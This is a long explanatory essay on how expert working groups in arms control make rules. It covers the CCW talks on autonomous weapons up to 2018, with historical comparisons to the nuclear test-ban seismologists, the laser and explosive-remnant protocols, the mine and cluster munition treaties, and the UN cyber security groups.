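# Expert working groups and the search for shared rules on military AI

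## What an expert working group is and how it makes rules

In arms control, an expert working group is a body that governments set up to study a weapon or to draft language about it, with a limited task and usually a deadline. Such groups write reports, and governments decide what to do with them, since the groups cannot make law themselves. The group at the centre of the debate on military AI has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss weapons that pick their own targets. It works under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. This treaty has separate protocols that restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the United Nations treaty register lists 128 parties to it. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend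 two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

Other groups, some of them outside the UN, deal with military AI more broadly. Scientists and former officials have also met unofficially to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. It is still unclear whether any type of group could write rules for AI in the command of nuclear forces.

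### Four basic terms

Military AI covers every military use of artificial intelligence, including weapons, planning, intelligence and advice to commanders. Much of it does not fire weapons, such as the software that the US Defense Department's Project Maven trained from 2017 to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, so that analysts had less footage to search by eye.

An autonomous weapon system is a narrower category, covering weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once a person has activated them. (CCW documents add the word "lethal", hence the abbreviation LAWS.) Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if a person makes the targeting decisions. An autonomous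 weapon does not have to contain AI. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives at the radar transmitters it detects, was in service long before armies adopted machine learning.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A weapon that recognises tanks by their shape may find one easily, but someone still has to judge whether the crew is surrendering or whether a full bus has stopped beside it. Much of the Geneva debate concerns who makes that judgement and how long before the strike.

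Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. In the United States, satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, officers compare the signal with radar data, the president decides, and a radio link carries the order to a submarine. AI could be used at several points in this process.

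### Five kinds of group

| Kind of group | Who sits in it | Who appoints them | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended governmental group (the CCW model) | Any party to the treaty, with observers in the room | Each government picks its own delegation | Consensus | A report to the parties, with recommendations or draft elements of a rule |
| UN group with fixed membership | Experts from a limited number of states, often 15 to 25 | The Secretary-General, from people whom governments nominate | Consensus, by custom | A study or report to the General Assembly |
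| Scientific or technical group | Specialists, such as seismologists | Governments, at the request of a parent body | Usually consensus on the findings | Technical reports and trials of methods |
| Working group of willing states | Governments that accept an invitation | A host government or a core group invites; each guest picks its delegates | By rules the participants choose, which may allow a vote | A declaration, guidelines or a treaty among themselves |
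| Track 2 group | Scholars, scientists and former officials | The institutes that organise the meeting | No formal decisions | Papers, draft wording, personal contacts |

"Open-ended" here means open to all parties, not unlimited in time. According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the CCW group also admits states outside the treaty, international organisations, civil society and academics.

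The UN groups with fixed membership began as study panels. The Secretary-General may appoint one to examine an issue and report to the General Assembly, according to NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*, and UNODA's list of expert studies goes back to a 1962 report on the economic and social consequences of disarmament. Ebo and Prizeman, two UNODA officials, write in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that these groups increasingly function as negotiating forums, partly because the regular disarmament bodies have been stuck for so long. The groups have no formal rules of procedure, but by established practice every member must agree to a substantive recommendation. In some cases, a single expert's objection has prevented a report.

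Scientific groups work on narrower questions. The usual example is the group of seismologists that from 1976 studied how to detect underground nuclear tests. Groups of willing states can set their own terms more freely. The draft rules of procedure for the 1997 conference that Norway convened on banning anti-personnel mines allowed a two-thirds vote wherever consensus proved impossible. But states that dislike the project stay away, and the result does not bind them. In Track 2 meetings, nobody can commit a government, so participants can try out ideas that an ambassador could not raise without instructions. The Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957, are one example.

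The title "governmental expert" can mislead, because most of the people who hold it are diplomats and government lawyers. Military or technical advisers join them when their governments can spare some. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) defines a CCW delegation as a head and whatever other representatives and advisers the state needs, and requires no technical training. Even for a technical expert group on small arms, UNODA could only encourage states to include technical specialists in their delegations.

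### How consensus works

Ebo and Prizeman describe consensus as the absence of formal objection, where a request for a vote counts as an objection. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because a government can dislike much of a text, let it pass and put its complaints on the record. In July 2025 the United States let the final report of a UN working group on cyber security pass by consensus but dissociated itself from four paragraphs. If even one government maintains its objection, the group cannot make a decision.

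The consensus rule has a weaker legal basis in the CCW than delegates' habits suggest. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote on Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears neither in Article 8 of the convention, which governs amendments and new protocols, nor in the rules of procedure. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus. The rule on decisions only refers back to Article 8. Caughley concluded that a protocol needs consensus but that smaller decisions along the way, such as choosing between two competing drafts, do not. States have not followed this reading in practice. After the 2021 review conference, a meeting held roughly every five years that can open negotiations or renew a group's task, Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that a few countries had been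 able to prevent progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons.

By contrast, the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, decides by majority. Ebo and Prizeman count 63 draft proposals adopted at its 2025 session, 49 of which went to a vote. However, General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations.

### From a mandate to a protocol

For a CCW group, the path to a binding rule has nine steps.

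1. Mandate. The parties agree on a sentence or paragraph that fixes what the group may do, by when, and how it decides. The mandate of 2023, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group got ten meeting days a year. One state can stop this step, so the parties bargain hard over the words, and in 2023 they did so behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. One state can also obstruct the meeting itself. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, recounts how Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, which pushed that year's annual meeting into informal mode.

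2. Chair. A diplomat from one of the delegations runs the group; Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands did so under the 2023 mandate. Choosing a chair can cause delay too. For the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, the regional groups had no candidate until 17 October, when the Non-Aligned Movement put forward Uganda's ambassador on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and hold no general debate. The parties endorsed him by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. One objection would have been enough to sink it.

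3. Working papers. Delegations and observers submit proposals in writing. The 2026 papers that UNODA lists came from Türkiye, from Egypt (which has signed the treaty but had not joined it as of late 2025), from a non-governmental organisation and from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL. The list also includes the chair's summary of the first session. No state has to accept a paper, so a veto has little purpose here.

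4. Rolling text. The chair turns the discussion into a draft and revises it after each round of comments. Nothing in it is agreed until everything is. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, describes a draft in "boxes", one for each element of a possible instrument. During the September 2025 session the chair rewrote the first box in time for Thursday's debate, and on Friday delegations discussed new wording from the ICRC. Caughley said of an earlier chair's draft that it had no status beyond that of a working paper. A state therefore cannot veto the chair's draft. But the chair knows that every state can veto the next step, and drafts accordingly.

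5. Report. The group adopts its report by consensus, and one state can block it or bargain out the passages it dislikes. The round of meetings that closed in April 2021 ended without an agreed substantive report, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and the chair issued a summary under his own responsibility instead. In 2026 the group did better: in a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair tells the parties that it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

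6. Decision by the parties. The annual meeting or the review conference receives the report and can open negotiations, extend the group's work or let the matter drop. By practice this takes consensus, so one state can stop it again, even if that state let the report through a few weeks earlier.

7. Negotiation. The normal way in is a negotiating mandate from step six. Article 8 contains another. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree (eighteen at the least), the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference and invite all states. No single state can prevent that. With 128 parties, a majority on the natural reading is 65. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to move to negotiations on the basis of the Geneva group's text. Declaring readiness is some way short of asking for a conference,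 though, and the conference would then run into step eight.

8. Protocol. One state can stop the adoption of the finished text. Article 8 also lets every state at such a conference participate fully, whether or not it has joined the convention, so the majority route could even bring in additional objectors.

9. Ratification. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and it binds only those that consent. One state can no longer stop the others here. It can stay out. A state that has joined can leave on a year's notice, unless it is at war when the year runs out, in which case its obligations last until the conflict ends.

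### Why governments use such groups, and the charge of delay

Governments that cannot agree on whether to ban a weapon can often still discuss what the weapon is, and an expert group lets them do so without committing to anything by attending. The group turns the political question into one of drafting, such as whether a definition covers air defence systems, or one of fact, such as whether instruments can tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. In Geneva, the phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted no new law to edit the same paragraph.

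The consensus rule helps to keep the second sort of government in the talks. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with drawing militarily significant states into the CCW, and some participants in the talks on autonomous weapons doubt that the world needs new rules at all. The work may also have some value even if it doesn't produce a treaty. Diplomats treat wording that has passed by consensus as "agreed language" and can reuse it elsewhere without renegotiating it, although governments sometimes disown what they once accepted.

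An expert group's goals have to fit the time it has. Before a UN group on verifying nuclear disarmament first met, the conference report *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018) advised it not to be overly ambitious, because it had three meetings in one year for a subject that would take decades.

The usual objection is that low commitment also suits a government that wants no rule. It can attend every session, ask for another definition and cite the talks as proof of good faith. Reaching Critical Will has described CCW parties debating for hours over whether to include a document number. Ahead of the 2026 review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reported the view of three campaign organisations that, without a mandate to negotiate, talks would keep stalling while armies continued to develop and deploy the weapons.

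These organisations want a treaty, so their account of other people's motives needs some caution. They have a point about the time taken. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the formal group first sat in 2017. Under the 2023 mandate, the group was to finish its work preferably before the end of 2025, but it finished in September 2026, after thirty scheduled meeting days over three years. The slow pace does not show how much of the delay was deliberate, because sincere disagreement under a consensus rule would look much the same from outside. The delegation that objects is not always alone, either. Ebo and Prizeman note that in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, other states can "hide behind" the one that blocks.

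Delay also depends on whether the governments that want a rule will wait. When CCW members could not agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, or make progress on cluster munitions a decade later, many of these governments negotiated treaties elsewhere, without some of the main producers and users.

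## Expert groups before the military AI talks: nuclear tests, laser weapons, cluster munitions and cyber security

Governments had found consensus bodies too slow even before some of them gave up on the CCW talks on mines and cluster munitions. Expert groups on weapons date back to the 1950s, and the first important one dealt with nuclear tests.

### Seven weeks in Geneva, 1958

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and fear of fallout had made a test ban popular. But violations could be hard to detect. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris across borders, while a deep underground test may produce only a tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the earthquakes that happen every day. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could catch a violator. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,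 initially refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter, but then agreed.

According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government saw the technical talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the US government thought they would show whether a treaty was feasible at all. The Americans sent three scientists and some junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior foreign ministry official. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account by Scoville, describes one Western team, drawn from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

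The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, and only one accepted way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first pull it down at some of them. The method works only if several stations record that first movement clearly, so the argument in Geneva was largely about how many stations to build.

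The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts with about ten seismometers each, plus ten ships, and expected them to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan but did not settle who could order an inspection of a suspicious site. The West wanted unexplained events to trigger inspections automatically, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection.

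Eisenhower responded immediately to the experts' conclusions, which the Secretary-General circulated as the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). He stressed that Soviet experts had agreed with them and offered to negotiate a suspension of nuclear tests on the basis of the report. Talks opened on 31 October.

In January 1959, the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new underground tests in Nevada showed Penney's network would identify explosions reliably only from about 20 kilotons, four times the agreed figure. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. At about the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet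 delegates refused to consider the Nevada data because the instruments differed from those the conference had specified, and they asked why a government that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. A second technical working group met in late 1959 but could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached three national statements instead.

Romney's number was badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero. Part of the error lay in converting tremors into explosive power, for which Romney apparently used the relation

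m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. A magnitude of 4.75 then corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements in Nevada gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, or roughly 10 kilotons for the same tremor. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits waves better, the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, which gives only 2.5 kilotons. In early 1960 both governments accepted magnitude 4.75 as a possible limit on underground tests. Neither knew that it would have restricted Soviet testing at that site to about an eighth of the yield the Americans had in mind.

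The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales argue that by the end of the 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network, and that the network would have done about ten times better. But nobody could have proved this with the records of one small explosion. The experts also could not say how many missed tests a government would tolerate.

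### The seismologists' second attempt, 1976 to 1996

Scientists continued to meet in Geneva from time to time. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the group that resulted. The negotiating body now called the Conference on Disarmament set up that group, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), on 22 July 1976 on a Swedish proposal.

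The group's mandate was to specify a system of stations, communications and data centres for detecting and identifying seismic events. It did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable. Experts from 21 member states and six invited non-member states attended at least one of the first four sessions. Console's attendance list includes no Soviet or British expert at the opening session, though both countries joined soon afterwards.

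Members wrote papers for each session, and the scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of Norway, compiled them into a report. The first report, in 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty observatories and divided their data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was the waveform itself, which stations would send only on request because it was far bulkier. From 1980, five study groups did the detailed work. Three of them had one convenor from a Western country and one from the Soviet bloc. For example, a Canadian and an East German ran the group on stations.

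The group then tested its design. In *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, Romney, Campanella and colleagues (1986) describe the first trial from the American side. This is the same Carl Romney, 25 years later. At each station, an analyst measured the recorded signals. A national centre put the measurements into an agreed format and sent them over the network that weather services use for their reports. International centres used a Swedish computer program to work out which readings from different stations belonged to the same event. They then calculated where and when each event had happened and sent the list to every participant. Each government could decide for itself whether anyone had tested a bomb.

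| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 after one year |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 42 primary and 85 auxiliary after one year |
| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Continuous records from primary stations, others on request |
| International centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, in Arlington, Virginia |

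A political disagreement did arise in the group in March 1986. Some delegations wanted its future work to take account of the state of the test-ban talks, and others replied that this was outside its technical responsibilities. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) simply sets out both positions. The following year the members agreed on a second, larger test.

That trial exposed many faults. The group's own report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) says that about a fifth of the 65,000 signal readings arrived late and that the centres left more than half of them unmatched to any event. All four centres had found only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins. Around half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had very few stations. The group also acknowledged that after fifteen years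 it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a tremor, a question that had divided the technical working group of late 1959. Its members could cooperate through the worst years of the 1980s partly because they had left that question to governments.

The third test replaced the four centres with a single one. By then the Cold War was over, and negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994. The group presented its plan in March. The negotiators saw that they could take over the data centre largely as designed, according to the history published by NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute that supplied the group's scientific secretary. The treaty's 50 primary seismic stations came largely from those in the test, and its 120 auxiliary stations came from the group's proposal with slight changes. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, still reported uneven coverage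 and much work to do before the network could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty lets inspectors search.

NORSAR and Console both write as insiders and may give the seismologists more credit than a diplomat would. But the station lists are hard to dispute, and a comparison of the technologies considered for the treaty also supports their account. Negotiators left out satellites, mainly because of the cost, and other technologies that few countries had shared or tested together. Shared experience was not essential, though, since the treaty included monitoring of radioactive particles, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, with which countries had much less shared experience than with seismology.

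Scientific experts also helped negotiators find compromises. Late in 1995, China asked for an underwater sound station north of Norway, but Russia would not accept one. During a break, two Norwegian experts worked out that a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen could detect sound waves from the ocean when they struck the steep shore. Their delegation proposed using that station, and everyone agreed.

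In August 1996 India and Iran blocked the final text in the Conference on Disarmament, which worked by consensus, and the experts could do nothing about this last obstacle. Belgium submitted the text as a national paper, Australia took it to the General Assembly, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. China, India and the United States are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring system, still describes its job as preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The network is already working. It has about 300 stations (NORSAR, 2025) and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

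### Two protocols the CCW did agree

States discussed blinding laser weapons in the CCW before any army had made much use of them. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of eye doctors, laser specialists, military officers and lawyers. These experts had no power to negotiate. They established what a laser does to a retina at battlefield distances and found that doctors mostly could not repair the damage.

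The CCW's own expert group met four times between February 1994 and January 1995 to prepare the treaty's first review conference. Johan Molander of Sweden chaired the group, which was open to the parties, with other states and the ICRC observing. It dealt mainly with landmines, and lasers were added to the agenda. The US military had opposed a ban, partly because its forces relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. On 1 September 1995 William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. That autumn the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser meant for use against enemy optics that could also have damaged eyes. A Chinese company was already advertising its own portable laser.

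The review conference adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed", as their only combat function or one of several, to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses. The protocol defines such blindness as a serious and irreversible loss of sight, worse than 20/200 on an optician's chart with both eyes open. Rangefinders and lasers that attack sensors remain legal, even if they blind someone by accident. On a literal reading, a weapon designed only to injure soldiers who are looking through binoculars is also legal. The protocol does not provide for inspections or prohibit development or production.

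All five permanent members of the Security Council have since joined the protocol on blinding lasers, the United States last, in 2009. No army is known to have fielded these weapons in large numbers. The protocol may have helped, but armies already had cheaper ways of putting a soldier out of action, and nobody can tell how much each reason mattered.

The second success concerned unexploded shells, bombs and grenades, which kill people after a war ends. The ICRC proposed new rules in 2000. The review conference of December 2001 set up an expert group open to all parties, and Chris Sanders, a Dutch ambassador, coordinated its work on these remnants. The group only discussed the problem for the first year. In December 2002 the parties gave it a mandate to negotiate an "instrument" on what should happen after a conflict, without specifying whether the result would be binding. They adopted a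 binding protocol on 28 November 2003. The CCW parties used similarly ambiguous wording in their 2023 mandate on autonomous weapons.

The protocol sets out duties for dealing with the remnants of munitions but does not ban anything. A party that controls territory after the fighting must mark and clear the remnants there. A party that fired the munitions but does not control the ground must help with money, equipment or people, where feasible. Armed forces must record what they fire and where, as far as practicable, and hand over the information afterwards to help clearance teams. Many of these duties are qualified in similar ways, and the measures to make munitions more reliable are voluntary. China, Russia and the United States all joined.

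The negotiators reached agreement partly because they had set aside the issue of cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets over a wide area and leave behind a great many duds. The group went on studying the design and use of these weapons, but the protocol contains no specific limits on them.

### The two weapons that left the building

The CCW was at its weakest on landmines, partly because even the rule it produced let armies go on using them. The conference that adopted the laser protocol in October 1995 broke up without agreement on mines. After two more sessions, the parties adopted an amended protocol in May 1996. Anti-personnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy or deactivate themselves, so that no more than one in a thousand would still work after 120 days. Governments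 could put off some of these requirements for nine years.

Many governments and the campaigners who worked with them wanted anti-personnel mines banned. In October 1996 Canada invited like-minded states to a meeting in Ottawa, where fifty of them declared support for a ban. At the end Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised most of the delegates by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty. Austria wrote a draft, and meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels prepared the text. The process had no expert group of the kind used under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States could take part if they supported a ban, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a coalition of charities were present throughout.

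The final negotiation took place in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, the right to keep mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a delay before key obligations applied. The other delegations declined these requests, any of which could have held up the text in the CCW, and the United States announced that it would not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and both Koreas also stayed out.

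The ban on cluster munitions came about in much the same way a decade later. When the review conference of November 2006 refused to open negotiations on them, Norway announced that it would start its own. In February 2007, 46 governments in Oslo committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. The negotiators decided on technical grounds which weapons to exempt. A munition falls outside the ban if it contains fewer than ten bomblets, each weighing more than four kilograms, and each bomblet seeks out a single target and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Britain, France and Germany joined the treaty and gave up large stockpiles, but China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States stayed out.

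CCW experts kept working on their own cluster munitions agreement until 2011. The last draft would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones, some only for a transition period. The United States, backed by other major producers, argued that this would at least cover states that would never accept the Oslo treaty. About fifty governments that wanted stricter rules, many of them parties to that treaty, refused to approve the weaker standard. Because the CCW decides by consensus, their refusal ended the talks without an agreement.

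Moving the talks on mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW had a large but incomplete effect. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the United States hardly used mines after 1991 even though it never joined. But Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, both sides in that war have used cluster munitions, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both weapons. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five are close to Russia, which never joined the treaty. Campaigners who want to take autonomous weapons outside the CCW cite Ottawa and Oslo as precedents, which now include these withdrawals.

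### The UN cyber groups

Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998, and the UN responded in its usual way, by convening a group of governmental experts with fixed membership. The first group, with fifteen members, could not agree on a report in 2005. Two later groups agreed on reports, and the one that reported in 2013 affirmed that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of computers.

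The group of 2014 and 2015 had twenty members, including China, Russia and the United States, and a Brazilian chair. Its mandate was to study threats and possible norms of behaviour, not to draft a treaty. The experts, mostly diplomats, met behind closed doors for four one-week sessions and produced eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. They should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or attack its computer emergency teams. They should respond when another state asks for help, and report software vulnerabilities responsibly. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report.

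In December 2015, a few months after the experts finished, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Moscow denies such accusations. A voluntary norm gives other governments a standard to cite, but the UN group had created no common way to establish who had broken it. It had no equivalent of the seismologists' stations, which give every government the same record of a tremor.

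The next group, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in June 2017. It had moved from discussing whether international law applies in cyberspace to discussing how it applies. Western experts wanted the report to refer to self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to a wrong) and IHL. Cuba's expert objected publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and legitimise military responses. China and Russia had similar reservations.

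In 2018 the General Assembly set up both an open-ended working group for all UN members, sponsored by Russia, and another expert group of 25, sponsored by the United States. Many diplomats expected them to produce competing rules. Both reported by consensus in 2021, the open-ended group in March and the smaller one in May. They kept the eleven norms, and the smaller group added guidance on how to carry them out. The smaller group also avoided the dispute of 2017 by noting in its report that IHL applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. Each side could accept this wording, which does not settle, for example, what an army may do to a hospital's computers.

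A second open-ended group worked from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Its most practical product was a directory of contacts, launched in 2024, that helps governments find the right office in another capital during an incident. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the group's July 2025 final report. The report provided for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all UN members, decides by consensus and has two thematic groups. Its organisational session was due by March 2026. Its members still disagree over whether the voluntary norms are enough, as Western governments generally hold, or whether the world needs a treaty, as Russia argues.

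### What separated success from failure

The Vienna conference of autumn 1995 is the most useful comparison because the same delegations, under the same president and the same consensus rule, agreed on lasers and deadlocked on mines. The consensus rule therefore cannot explain the difference by itself. Armies had millions of mines in store and plans that depended on them, whereas few had a blinding laser, and the American military had just decided it could do without one. Explosive remnants fit the same pattern, since the protocol called for governments to clean up and keep records but let them keep their weapons. A consensus group seems able to ban what its most powerful members are willing to give up. The cluster munitions talks of 2011 complicate this, because by then the big producers were willing to give something up, but others thought it too little.

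It also seems to help when experts have a question they can answer before governments settle the politics, but the test-ban record suggests that this is not enough. The scientists of 1958 had such a question, but they had only seven weeks and a single test to learn from, and two governments were waiting to use the answer. Their successors had twenty years and three trials, and they could publish embarrassing error rates without wrecking a negotiation, because for most of that time there was none. Their design was ready when a negotiation finally began, though they did not cause it to begin. Had the Cold War lasted another decade, the same group with the same data might now look like an example of experts kept busy while governments went on testing.

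Agreement in the cyber groups depended mainly on how much the experts left unsaid. They agreed on voluntary norms in 2015, failed in 2017 when some of them wanted to spell out the law on retaliation, and agreed again in 2021 on more careful wording. Relations between Washington and Moscow were hardly better in 2021 than in 2017, so they do not explain the recovery. Competition between the two new groups may have helped, because neither sponsor wanted its own group to be the one that failed, but this is a guess about motives that the closed sessions make difficult to check.

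The states that left the consensus body secured a test-ban text and two weapons bans, none of which had a chance of adoption where any state could veto them. In each case, some of the states whose behaviour mattered most did not join.

Four cases support few conclusions beyond these. They cover about a dozen groups and conferences, which people remember partly because something dramatic happened in them. A group that met for years and produced a report nobody read is less likely to appear in a comparison. The conditions also tend to occur together. A weapon that no army values will probably attract a narrow mandate, relaxed military advisers and an easy consensus, and the cases do not show which of these caused the outcome. Timing also limits the comparison, because the laser protocol, the test-ban text and the mine treaty all date from 1995 to 1997, when Russia was weak, the United States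 was confident and arms control was easier than before or since. Timing does not explain the contrast between lasers and mines, because both were under negotiation in the same weeks. The case for long mandates and joint trials rests largely on one group of seismologists.

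## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2023

The talks on autonomous weapons began without most of the advantages that had helped earlier expert groups. Several large armies wanted more autonomy in their weapons, and governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

Campaigners and lawyers raised the subject first. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "killer robots". In the same week the US Defense Department issued a directive that permitted autonomous weapons if commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The following spring Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. In November 2013 the CCW parties decided to hold a four-day meeting of experts. Its mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was only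 "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The chair would write the report under his own responsibility, so delegations did not have to agree on its contents.

### Three informal meetings

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first meeting in May 2014. It drew record attendance, according to UN Geneva (2014), and covered ethical, legal, military and technical issues. The meeting had no formal outcome, only a four-page summary from the chair (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban, while many other delegations had not yet settled on a position.

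Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, argued in 2013 that attacks should remain under "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* describes this idea as the main common ground of the 2014 meeting. Delegations could support it easily because it didn't specify how much control was enough.

Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two meetings, each a week long, in April 2015 and April 2016. They made little progress on substance. Just Security (2016) observed that the four main questions of 2014 were still open: definitions, human control, accountability and the legal review of new weapons. According to UNODA, the 2016 meeting's mandate added the power to recommend further work by consensus, and the meeting recommended a formal expert group.

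The review conference of December 2016 set up that group and gave it ten days in 2017 under Amandeep Singh Gill of India (United Nations, 2017). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) pointed out that negotiations could begin from such a group at any point, as they had with blinding lasers. The group's task was only to look for recommendations on which everyone could agree. It lost half its first year because too many governments had not paid their dues, and it met only in November.

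### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Some governments wanted to define autonomous weapons before negotiating rules, because a defence ministry cannot judge a prohibition until it knows which of its weapons it would lose. Russia added that nobody had a working example to define. Others answered that drafters usually settle a definition together with the rule, because the rule's purpose determines how wide the definition should be. In 2014 France and the United States both called a definition premature, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

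Four years later, the formal group still had no definition of autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists nine descriptions that delegations had suggested. It does not identify which delegation suggested each one, but several match published national positions.

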